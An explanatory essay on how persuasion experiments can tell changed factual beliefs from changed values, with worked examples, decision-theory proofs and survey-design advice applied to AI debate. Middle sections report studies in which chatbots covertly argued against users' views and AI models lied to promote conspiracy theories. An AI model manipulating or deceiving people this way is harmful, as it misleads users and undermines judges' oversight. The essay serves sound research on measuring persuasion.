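# Telling changed factual beliefs from changed values in persuasion experiments

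## What a change of opinion can hide

In a persuasion experiment, researchers give people a message, such as an advertisement, a news article or a conversation with a chatbot, and measure whether their opinions change. Typically, participants rate a policy or a candidate on a scale, receive either the message or an unrelated one, and then give their rating again. Because the messages are assigned at random, the difference between the two groups is a good estimate of how much the message changed people's opinions, but it doesn't show why they changed. Two people might give the same higher rating to a minimum wage increase, one because she now expects fewer job losses from it, and the other because he expects the same job losses as before but minds them less.

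### Beliefs, values, weights and attitudes

A factual belief is how likely a person thinks a statement about the world is to be true, for example that a policy will have a given effect. An attitude is a person's overall support for or opposition to the policy. Psychologists have long used the words in roughly this way. In *Attitudes*, the opening chapter of a handbook, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) describe a belief as the perceived likelihood that an object has some attribute, and an attitude as a tendency to evaluate something with favour or disfavour. They add that people can check at least some beliefs against the world. People from quite different groups can test whether water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and will agree on the result, but a similar test would produce agreement on few political attitudes.

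Beliefs and attitudes are not perfectly distinct. Albarracin and colleagues concede that a favourable attitude could be treated as a belief that the thing is good, but they keep the terms apart because the two have different properties and often different effects. The overlap matters when writing survey questions, because "How likely is it that this policy would be a good thing?" is worded as a question about belief but measures an attitude.

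A value is how good or bad a person considers an outcome, regardless of how likely it is. Political scientists often use the word more broadly. *Preference Change in Competitive Political Environments*, Druckman and Lupia's review of research on how political preferences change, adopts the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account, in which values concern desirable end states or ways of behaving, hold across situations, guide choices, and are ranked by importance. Equality is a value in that sense. Someone who prizes equality will normally also place a high value on a particular outcome, such as a smaller gap between rich and poor. Only this narrower kind of value can go into a calculation.

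The last term, weight, is how much a value the person already holds counts in a particular decision. Much of what political scientists call framing is an attempt to shift weights. Druckman and Lupia give the example of a welfare reform that one politician presents as a matter of equality and an opponent as a matter of individualism. If the audience already holds both values, neither politician has to persuade them to adopt a new one. In 2004 experiments that the review describes, Sniderman and Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When participants saw a free-speech frame and a public-safety frame together, the two cancelled out and people went with whichever value they generally cared about more. Chong and Druckman then varied the source, so that some frames came from a major local newspaper and others from a high school paper, and the credible paper's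 frame had a much larger effect. This does not quite fit the idea that frames only shift weights. Credibility is normally a reason to believe someone's facts, so frames probably carry some information too.

### The expectancy-value formula

The standard way of putting likelihoods and values together is the expectancy-value formula, which goes back to the psychologists Milton Rosenberg, in 1956, and Martin Fishbein, in 1963. A person's attitude is a sum over the consequences that the person has in mind, and each consequence contributes its believed likelihood times its value:

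A = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p is the likelihood of a consequence, v is its value, and A is the attitude.

Rosenberg and Fishbein worded the questions differently. Tuncalp and Sheth compared their models using brands of shampoo. For Fishbein's version, participants rated how probable it was that a brand controls dandruff and how good or bad dandruff control is. For Rosenberg's, they rated how far the brand would block or attain dandruff control and how much satisfaction dandruff control would give them. Researchers have argued about whether the two versions are conceptually equivalent, but both use one question for what the thing does and another for how much the person cares.

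Suppose a judge, the person or AI model that hears the arguments and decides, has to rate a plan to close a town's main street to cars. The judge cares about two consequences. Cleaner air has a likelihood of 0.4 and a value of 5, and lost trade for the shops has a likelihood of 0.6 and a value of minus 5. The score is minus 1, so the judge is mildly against the plan. Then somebody argues for the closure, and the judge changes sides.

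| The judge | Cleaner air | Lost trade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the argument | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.6 × (−5) = −3 | −1 |
| now thinks cleaner air likelier | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.6 × (−5) = −3 | +1 |
| now values cleaner air more | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × (−5) = −3 | +1 |

The verdict, which is the judge's decision or final rating, is numerically the same in the last two rows, but one judge reached it by doubling the likelihood and the other by doubling the value. If the argument rested on an air-quality study that turns out to contain an error, the first judge should go back to 0.4 and to opposing the plan, while the second has no reason to change. If the next proposal is a ban on wood stoves, the second judge will view it more favorably than before, but the first will not, unless the study was also about stoves.

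A change in weights can produce the same result. If each product has a multiplier that starts at 1, the speaker can raise the multiplier for cleaner air to 2 by persuading the judge that this particular decision is about air. Cleaner air then contributes 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4, and the score is again plus 1, although the judge still expects the same effects and holds the same values.

Papers use the name "expectancy value model" for different formulas. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, uses it for a model that defines an attitude as a sum of evaluations, each multiplied by a weight. The weights represent salience and add up to one, and likelihood no longer appears as a separate term. In his example, a person expects a housing development to help the economy and harm the environment, so their attitude depends on how much each consideration counts. Readers who see the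 name in a paper need to check which quantities the author multiplied, because a consequence can become more salient without seeming any more probable.

The formula closely resembles expected utility, the rule economists use to score an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. When the probabilities are the decider's own, the result is called subjective expected utility. Ajzen (2015), in *Consumer attitudes and behavior*, calls the two models structurally similar but notes a difference. In subjective expected utility, the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities must sum to one. The expectancy-value formula doesn't require this. The 0.4 and 0.6 in the street example sum to one only by coincidence. A closed street can have both cleaner air and emptier shops, so the formula still works if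 the first likelihood rises to 0.8 and the sum becomes 1.4.

The two sums still agree if having both consequences is worth exactly the sum of their separate values. Suppose the judge initially gives cleaner air a probability of 0.4 and lost trade a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. There are then four possible outcomes: both happen (probability 0.24, worth 5 − 5 = 0), only cleaner air (0.16, worth 5), only lost trade (0.36, worth −5), and neither (0.24, worth 0). The expected utility is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, as before. Independence makes the arithmetic easier, but the sums would agree without it. They would differ if, for example, clean air on a street with no shops left were worth nothing to the judge.

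*The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review of decision research that places most expectancy-value models in the expected-utility family, reports that weighted sums predict people's decisions well even when people reach those decisions in a quite different way. Researchers can often replace the estimated weights with plus one for each good feature and minus one for each bad feature, and predict about as well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people multiply likelihoods by values in their heads. The expectancy-value formula is still useful as a precise definition of what it would mean for an attitude to change because of a belief, with everything else held constant.

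### What persuasion studies record

Ajzen notes that researchers in the expectancy-value tradition ask people directly how likely they think an outcome is and how good or bad they think it would be. Recent experiments on AI persuasion mostly ask only for people's overall attitude.

A good example is the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot platform, let registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the assistant in the stealth group argued against the participant's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified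 assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about it. The stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 standard deviations (about half a point) for the single open conversation. Expressed as votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

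The main outcome is an index of three ratings: agreement that the government should provide a basic income, support for the $1,500 version (the percentage points come from this rating alone), and agreement that every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on, whether or not they work. None of the three measures what participants think a basic income would do to employment, prices or poverty. Participants could come to agree with the last statement, even though it sounds like a pure statement of value, after learning that cash payments discourage work less than they had feared. Velez and colleagues also asked participants whether they had learned something from the conversation, but that question measures how the conversation felt to them rather than what they now believe.

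The study set out to measure how much covert persuasion achieves in ordinary use, and it does that well, but it does not show what the half-point consists of. Velez and colleagues suggest that the stealth messages may have failed partly because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained conversation dense with information. The sentences that named basic income ran to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. If information changed participants' support, their expectations about basic income should have shifted too. The three ratings cannot show whether they did. The stealth instruction also left the kind of argument open. It called for a sentence or two for or against the policy, which could have been about fairness as easily as about jobs.

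Measuring opinion more often does not help with this. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a rating after every message from an AI persuader. About half of them barely moved, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. The paper calls the rating a belief, but the question was "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?", on a scale from 0 to 100, and the propositions ranged from "Social media are making people stupid" to "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role". The first is at least roughly a claim about the world, but the second is a decision, and agreement with it depends on both what the person expects from a new job and how much they mind the stress of the old one. In one condition, with 76 people, Moore and colleagues also asked about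 the supporting beliefs before and after the conversation, which is much closer to what is needed but still leaves values unmeasured.

Other prominent studies have outcomes of the same kind. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a news report on experiments with voters, gives the American result as a shift of nearly four points in candidate support on a 100-point scale. The final experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured real donations, and AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. A donation is better evidence than a survey answer that something changed, but what changed is just as ambiguous, since the donor may think the charity more effective than before or may care more about the children. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to how quickly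 it produced large quantities of information, which suggests a change in beliefs. But that finding is about the messages, and a large number of facts can also work by keeping one consideration in front of the listener until it outweighs the others.

Guessing at the cause of an opinion can go badly wrong. In a 2002 survey, two-thirds of the Americans who stated a preference approved of President Bush's tax cuts. The political scientist Larry Bartels attributed this to "simple ignorance": people failed to connect the cuts with the inequality they disliked. This explanation is about beliefs and implies that better-informed people would have supported the cuts less. Lupia and colleagues reanalyzed the data. As Druckman and Lupia recount it (Lupia was a party to the dispute), conservatives and Republicans who scored higher on Bartels's measure of knowledge supported the cuts just as much as those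 who scored lower, or more. Bartels's analysis had assumed that everyone would draw the same conclusion from the same information, so it could not account for informed people who wanted different things.

### Why the cause matters in AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack the weak points in each other's case. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still reach the right answer.

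When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often judges get it right, and for many purposes that count is enough. The question of whether to close the main street has no known answer, so researchers see only the verdict, and there is a proof that choices alone cannot separate a changed belief from a changed value. A debater who uses a sound traffic study to move the judge's likelihood from 0.4 to 0.8 has done what debate is for, but one who gets the judge to value clean air twice as much has changed the standard the judge was there to apply. That change is not necessarily bad, since people do learn from moral argument, and a reminder about children with asthma may correct a real oversight. But a town that appointed the judge to apply the town's priorities would want to know whether the judge's beliefs or values had changed.

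Even a change in factual belief informs the judge only if the new belief is closer to the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When the models were allowed to lie, belief rose substantially among participants who heard the case for the theory and fell substantially among those who heard the case against it, and participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead. A judge whose estimate of the chance of cleaner air rose from 0.4 to 0.8 has changed a factual belief, but is worse informed than before the debate if the true chance is 0.3.

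## Why verdicts alone cannot separate beliefs from values

A single verdict on the street closure fits a changed belief as well as a changed value, and collecting more verdicts cannot settle which one changed. Researchers could put dozens of variants of the plan to the judge, some with compensation for residents and some with a toll for drivers, but more than one set of likelihoods and values would always fit all the answers. This would be true even of a complete record of everything the person would choose. Economists call this the identification problem. Identification is the question of whether data, even in unlimited quantity, could single out one explanation from its rivals.

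### The same choices from different beliefs

The proof uses subjective expected utility, the rule from the previous section that multiplies utilities by a person's own probabilities. A state is one way the world might turn out, for example that closing the street cleans the air. Write m(s) for the probability that the person gives to state s, and u(s) for the utility (the economists' word for value) of what an option brings in that state. The person chooses the option with the highest score. Now take any other set of probabilities n(s), as long as none of them is zero. The derivation, which Baccelli (2019) gives in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, takes two lines:

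score = Σ m(s) × u(s)

= Σ n(s) × [m(s)/n(s)] × u(s)

The second line only multiplies and divides by n(s), so the score is the same. A different person, who holds the probabilities n(s) and whose utilities in each state are m(s)/n(s) times as large, would calculate the same score for every option. The two people therefore make all the same choices.

In the street example, a judge who thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the closure will clean the air, and values that at 5, gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 for the cleaner-air part of the score. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 and 0.6, the utility in the clean-air state has to be multiplied by 0.8/0.4 = 2 to keep the score the same. That makes it 10, while the utility in the other state stays zero under any multiplier, so the score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. A probability of 0.1 and a value of 40 would also give 4.

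However, the multiplier applies to everything the judge might receive in that state. If the plan comes with $100 in compensation, the second judge must value the $100 twice as much as the first judge does when the air improves, and only a third as much (0.2/0.6) when it does not.

Verdicts on related proposals, such as the ban on wood stoves, can help separate beliefs from values, but only if the judge values clean air equally whichever policy produces it, and if the debate didn't change the judge's beliefs about stoves. The verdicts don't show whether either condition holds.

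### Assuming that a dollar is always a dollar

It seems odd that $100 should be worth more when the air is clean, and economists usually assume that a given prize is worth the same to a person in every state. This assumption, called state-independent utility, solves the problem. If it holds for both people in the proof, the multiplier m(s)/n(s) must be the same in every state. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the multiplier must be one, so n(s) equals m(s).

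Bets can reveal beliefs. Someone who will pay up to $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the air improves thinks the chance of improvement is about 0.4, at least if the stakes are small enough that risk doesn't matter. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti even defined a person's probabilities as the rates at which they would bet. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, notes that these rates could also depend on how much an extra dollar is worth to the person in each state.

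How much something is worth to a person often depends on the state of the world. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, mention an umbrella, which people like to have in the rain but would rather leave at home in the sun, and life insurance, where a person may feel differently about financial risk depending on whether he will be alive to cope with the losses. Assuming that worth doesn't depend on the state is reasonable when people have no stake in the answer, as with the weather in a distant city, but they usually do have a stake in contested questions.

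Suppose the judge owns a shop on the main street and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the closure will reduce her trade. If it does, she will be short of cash, and a dollar will be worth three times as much to her. A ticket that pays a dollar if trade falls is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to her, while a ticket that pays a dollar if trade holds up is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She prefers the first ticket for the same reason that people insure their houses. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will put her belief at 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, and wrongly conclude that she thinks a fall in trade is more likely than not.

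*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) gives a more extreme case. A local expert believes a candidate will win an election, but she regards his victory as such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. She would therefore never bet anything on his winning, and anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she thought he had no chance.

### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

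The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard argument that choices do reveal beliefs. In 1954 he proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, or consistency conditions, they fit expected utility with a single set of probabilities. The best-known objection comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Aumann's example, a man, called Mr. Smith in Baccelli's retelling, has a wife who needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out what he thinks of her chances.

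Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith's attitude to money might change if his wife died. He might become more cautious with it, or he might renounce it and prefer having less. In both cases his bets would violate one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist would notice a problem. He might instead stop caring about money, or enjoy it only half as much. In those two cases his bets would satisfy every axiom, but the decision theorist would infer the wrong probability from them. For example, if he thinks the operation has an even chance and would enjoy money half as much if she died, he bets as though success were twice as likely as failure, and the decision theorist infers a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. So satisfying Savage's axioms does not show that a person's utility is state-independent.

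Savage replied that the example misdescribes the outcomes. Mr. Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded", not between sums of money, and he may value those outcomes as differently as he likes. Baccelli finds this unattractive. Savage's theorem requires people to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, so Mr. Smith would have to consider an option that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. The new description also makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists routinely study it. Savage conceded that the problem was serious and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

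The reply does make clear that the probability an analyst infers depends on what counts as the same outcome in different states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example about two currencies, which Baccelli summarizes. Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. An analyst who treats a dollar as the constant outcome concludes that she gives the event a probability of 1/2. A second analyst offers her the same tickets in euros. She values the ticket that pays if the event doesn't happen twice as much as the other, because its €100 would be worth $200. If this analyst treats a euro as constant, he concludes that she gives the event a probability of only 1/3. Her preferences are the same throughout,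 and Savage's theorem gives each analyst a unique probability, but only relative to the currency he treats as constant.

For some purposes any convention will do. Karni and Schmeidler propose one for investment problems, which sets the worth of the first extra dollar to one in every state. The resulting probabilities correctly predict whether a cautious investor will buy a risky asset. But Karni and Schmeidler say these probabilities need not represent what the investor believes, and the probabilities can change when the investor gets richer. Such a convention would be enough for a persuasion researcher who only wanted to predict the next verdict on the same street, but not for one who wanted to know whether the judge learned something.

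### Tsakas's proxy method

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, offers a way to infer beliefs from bets even when people have a stake in the outcome. In his example, a man is paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would mean she puts his chance of recovery at 0.9. But money is worth much more to her if he recovers.

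Tsakas adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls the proxy. The husband unknowingly enters a trial of a new drug. The wife learns that he has a 0.5 chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which one he got. The researcher then asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and she says 0.8. When the researcher asks how likely it is if he stays paralyzed, she says 0.4.

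The researcher can safely pay her for accuracy on these questions. The payment for the first answer applies only if the husband recovers, and a dollar is then worth the same to her whether the pill was real or not. Likewise, whether the pill was real doesn't change what a dollar is worth to her if he stays paralyzed, which is when the payment for the second answer applies.

Now let p be her overall belief that he will recover. Her two answers have to average out to the 0.5 that she was told:

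0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5

This gives p = 0.25. Multiplying through fills in the rest of her beliefs:

| | He recovers | He stays paralyzed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| He had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The 0.25 includes the hope that the trial has given her. The placebo row alone shows what she would believe without the trial, because a placebo doesn't change his prospects. That probability is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, whereas the insurance policy had suggested 0.9. For both to be right, a dollar would have to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. That is hard to believe, but Tsakas chose the numbers only to illustrate the method.

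Tsakas's method still has to assume that once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took. This is much easier to accept than the assumption it replaces, that she has no stake in his recovery, though it would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She also has to believe the 0.5 and think that the drug makes a difference but the placebo doesn't. If she thought the drug was useless, both her answers would be 0.5 and any value of p would solve the equation. Tsakas compares the change of assumption to instrumental variables, a statistical technique in which researchers also replace an implausible assumption with one they can defend.

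He also explains how to build a proxy when no drug trial is available. In the street example, researchers could show the judge a forecast of cleaner air that came either from a traffic engineer or from a random draw. They would tell the judge what share of such favorable forecasts come from the engineer, then ask how likely it is that this one did if the air improves, and if it doesn't.

I would expect the answers to be noisy, and the arithmetic is unforgiving.

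If the wife had said 0.7 instead of 0.8, her inferred belief in recovery on the placebo would double to 0.2. If both her answers were above 0.5, no belief would fit them. Tsakas acknowledges that people find it hard to reason about "if he recovers" questions and often update their beliefs badly, but leaves those difficulties to other work.

### Stated probabilities and paid bets

In practice, an experiment has to measure beliefs with something other than the verdict. Measuring values separately would also work in principle, since dividing the judge's air score of 4 by a known value of 5 gives the likelihood of 0.8. A theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which Baccelli explains, uses this approach. Mr. Smith ranks imaginary lotteries that come with fixed odds of his wife's survival, so his ranking depends on his values and not on his own view of her chances. But nobody can actually offer him those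 odds, so the researcher has to take his word for what he would choose.

The simplest way to measure a belief is to ask the person what they believe. With no money at stake, it doesn't matter how much a dollar would be worth to them in each state. But the researcher has to rely on the person's honesty. A judge who has come to support the closure may say that cleaner air is 80% likely because that sounds like a good reason for the verdict, and the researcher will record a change of belief that never happened.

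Economists tend to distrust such answers and pay for accuracy instead, often with a scoring rule, a formula that pays more the closer the stated probability is to what happens. This discourages careless answers, but it brings back the identification problem, because choosing which probability to report amounts to choosing a bet. Under the most popular formula, which Tsakas analyzes, if the wife thinks recovery has an even chance and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if recovery happened, she does best by reporting 2/3 instead of 1/2. Likewise, a judge with a stake in the outcome of a policy debate has a reason to misreport when paid, even if she would have answered honestly without payment.

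## Measuring factual beliefs before and after

Researchers can find out whether an argument changed what a judge expects by asking about those expectations before and after the argument. Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues (2023), in *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change*, did this with statements about health. They asked 183 people to rate the accuracy of 16 statements from 1 to 100 and to divide a $100 donation among campaigns on the same topics. One statement was that a child's untreated wandering eye can cause permanent loss of vision. Participants then read which statements were true, rated them all again, and could change their donations. Those who came to believe a statement more tended to move money towards its campaign.

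A second experiment, with 393 Democrats and Republicans, used political statements and let people keep the money. This time, changes in belief led to changes in donations only for Democrats on Democratic topics, so people can apparently accept a fact without acting on it.

The design has a weakness that is easy to copy by accident. Just before the second rating, participants read "You will now see which statements are accurate and which are not," so someone who didn't believe the evidence could still give the expected answer. Every participant also saw the evidence, so we don't know how far the ratings would have drifted without it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of people's conversations with manipulative chatbots, belief ratings moved by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, but the effect was only about 0.15 standard deviations. Much of the movement was apparently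 in opposite directions and cancelled out, and some of it was probably people failing to reproduce their own earlier answers.

A control group that answers the questions twice, with an unrelated text in between, shows how much of the change in answers is noise. Researchers can also skip the first round of questions. Veeva's *Young adults responses to anti smoking messages*, a registry entry for a trial with 2,200 participants, describes a control group that answers questions about beliefs and intentions before seeing any messages. Because assignment to groups is random, those answers can serve as the "before" measurement for everyone, and nobody has to answer the same question twice. However, researchers learn only how average beliefs changed, not how any one person's did.

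### Writing the questions

The first step is to list the consequences that bear on the verdict. For the street closure, these might be air quality, trade, road injuries, noise, and traffic on neighboring streets. The researcher then writes each consequence as a statement that somebody could in principle check. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, define a factual question as one about statements whose truth people can learn. "The air will be cleaner" is too vague, since a single clear afternoon might count. A better version is "If the town closes the main street in April, the average nitrogen dioxide reading outside the town hall will be at least 20% lower over the following year than it was last year."

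Studies of AI persuasion often use more loosely worded statements. *The Hidden Puppet Master* acknowledges that participants may have understood "AI can provide emotional support" differently. A conversation could change someone's rating of that statement just by changing what they take "support" to mean. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, counts stronger agreement with a statement as a change in belief. One of its examples is a study by Karakaş and Jaeger, in which talking to a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is "necessary" and "natural". Nutritionists can study whether people need meat to stay healthy, but calling meat-eating "natural" at least partly expresses approval of it.

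Asking for probabilities is also better than asking for agreement. A judge who thinks there is a 60% chance that the closure will hurt trade may "strongly agree" that it will, because the prospect worries her a lot. Her worry is less likely to affect her answer if the question is "What are the chances, out of 100, that this will happen?" Accuracy ratings fall between these two measures, because 70 out of 100 could mean "probably true" or "roughly right".

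Yes-or-no questions lose even more information. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tests how six AI models respond to persuasion, counts a belief as changed when a model reverses its answer. This makes it easy to compare thousands of answers, but a drop in confidence from 51% to 49% would count as persuasion, while a rise from 55% to 95% would not.

The statement should also specify the size of the effect. Suppose the judge gives lost trade a likelihood of 0.6 and a value of −5, and imagines the shops losing a fifth of their sales. A debater convinces her that they would lose only a twentieth. She may keep the likelihood at 0.6 but change the value to −2. She would then seem to care less about the shopkeepers, when only her forecast has changed. One solution is to offer ranges, such as a fall of more than 15%, a fall of 5% to 15%, and anything better, and have the judge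 divide 100 points among them. This fits Bullock and Lenz's definition of a belief as a probability distribution over all possible answers.

Researchers should also ask what the judge expects if the street stays open. If she thinks electric cars will clean the air anyway, cleaner air gives her no reason to support the closure.

### Who should make the list

Researchers can write the list of consequences themselves or ask each judge to write one. A fixed list makes the answers comparable, and it can include consequences that the judge has never considered but a debater might raise. However, it may omit the consequences the judge cares about most, and asking about a consequence also draws the judge's attention to it. For example, a judge who has just estimated the risk of ambulance delays may take them into account for the first time.

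With open listing, the judge says what she thinks would happen and which consequences matter most to her. This used to be impractical in large experiments, because someone had to turn each answer into survey questions while the participant waited. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked participants to describe political issues that were important to them, then used the language model GPT-3 to turn their answers into seven-point rating questions. They measured attitudes, but the same procedure should work for beliefs.

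People often rate their most deeply held views at the top of the scale, which leaves no room to record that a view has become stronger. Velez and Liu developed new measures for their later experiments to deal with this ceiling effect. Probabilities have the same problem, because a judge who is already 95% sure of something can become much less sure but hardly more sure. Vlasceanu and colleagues avoided it by choosing health statements that a separate group had rated near the middle of the scale, but researchers can't do that with beliefs the judge supplies.

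Also, a judge may mention road injuries only after the debate, when it is too late to ask what she thought about them before. I would therefore combine the two methods by taking the common consequences from a pilot group and some practice debates, then adding one or two that each judge names herself. A focal belief is one that a person names as central to her attitude.

### Paying for accurate answers

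A scoring rule is proper if a person expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. The best-known proper rule is the quadratic rule. If the judge reports a probability r that the air will improve, it might pay her

payment = $10 × [1 − (x − r)²]

where x is 1 if the air improves and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she believes that the probability is 0.8. Her expected payment is 0.8 times what she gets if the air improves plus 0.2 times what she gets if it doesn't.

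| Her report | Payment if the air improves | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.8 | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 0.9 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |

A report that differs from her belief by d lowers her expected payment by $10 × d², so she does best to report 0.8. Some other formulas that pay more for closer reports would give her a reason to exaggerate. If the payment fell in proportion to the error, as in $10 × (1 − |x − r|), she would expect $6.80 from reporting 0.8 and $8.00 from reporting 1.

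Even under the quadratic rule, a judge who believes 0.8 but reports 0.9 loses only ten cents on average, and she may accept that to support her side. People who dislike risk also have a reason to report a probability closer to 0.5 than they believe, because at 0.5 the payment is the same whatever happens.

Paying judges for accuracy is a bad idea when nobody can settle the truth. If the town never closes the street, no one will learn how closing it would have affected the air. The researchers could treat an expert panel's or official report's conclusions as the truth, but the judge would then earn the most by predicting those conclusions. In a persuasion experiment, a debater might quote the report that determines the payments, giving even a judge who finds it unconvincing a reason to repeat its figures. It is better to leave such questions unpaid, though researchers could add a few paid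 ones about related facts that will soon be known, such as next month's traffic count.

### Cheering for a side

People sometimes give a factual answer they don't believe because it makes their party look good, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested for this by paying some participants for correct answers about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Without payment, the average answers of Democrats and Republicans differed by 12% of the scale in one experiment and 15% in the other. Small payments reduced these gaps to 5% and 6%, and the largest payment, a dollar per correct answer, reduced the gap by 80%.

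Bullock and Lenz report that the payments had larger effects on questions whose correct answers favored Republicans. This is evidence against the worry that people who want the money will give the answer they think academics believe, which they might assume is the liberal one.

Many of the participants didn't know the answers. They chose "don't know" 15% of the time when it earned nothing, and 46% of the time when it paid a little and a correct answer paid more. An argument can change a guess like this without changing a firm belief, so researchers should also ask people how sure they are of their probabilities. An answer of 50 out of 100 may come from careful thought or from having no idea.

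Payment can shrink the gap between the parties by making people more honest, but also by making them think harder. Bullock and Lenz describe a Republican who is unsure what happened to unemployment under President Obama. He may recall mostly bad news and sincerely conclude that unemployment rose. They call this congenial inference. Its difference from cheerleading matters for persuasion experiments because a judge who reasons her way to a convenient probability really has changed her belief, however poor the reasoning.

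Bullock and Lenz's clearest evidence of cheerleading comes from Schaffner and Luks, who showed people photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Selective memory can't explain this, since the participants only had to look at the pictures.

On other questions, people seem to mean what they say. After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats became much more pessimistic about the economy and Republicans much more optimistic. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that had not yet come out, and offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. Republicans were more optimistic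 than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, and this reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. Paying for predictions has the advantage that nobody can look up the answer, although the bonus did make Graham's participants more likely to search for information.

The judge of a debate may also report factual beliefs to show support for the side she has just chosen. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of research on this behavior, argues that the factual beliefs people report are often interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change.

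Asking for the probabilities before the verdict may or may not prevent such cheering. Bullock and Lenz note that partisan gaps can be large when factual questions come right after questions about voting. But they also describe an experiment by Huber and Yair in which people's ratings of candidates' attractiveness were less partisan after they had been able to express their party loyalty. Researchers can randomize the order to check whether it matters. They should also randomize the placement of questions about values, which may affect the answers about facts.

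### Beliefs that nobody measured

The main danger is that the researchers did not ask about the belief that changed. Suppose they asked the judge only about air and trade, but a debater persuades her that closing the street could prevent road injuries. She had given this no chance because she thought the street was already safe, but now she gives it a probability of 0.5.

| Consequence | Before the debate | After the debate |
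|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air (measured) | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Lost trade (measured) | 0.6 × (−5) = −3 | 0.6 × (−5) = −3 |
| Fewer injuries (not measured) | 0 × 4 = 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Score | −1 | +1 |

The researchers see the judge change sides while both of the likelihoods they measured stay the same. If they attribute whatever beliefs don't explain to values, they will wrongly conclude that her values changed. For example, a doubling of the value she places on cleaner air, from 5 to 10, would fit their data perfectly. Asking about her values would rule this out, because she would still say 5 and −5, but the unexplained two points would then look like a change in weights, even though she cares about the same things just as much as before.

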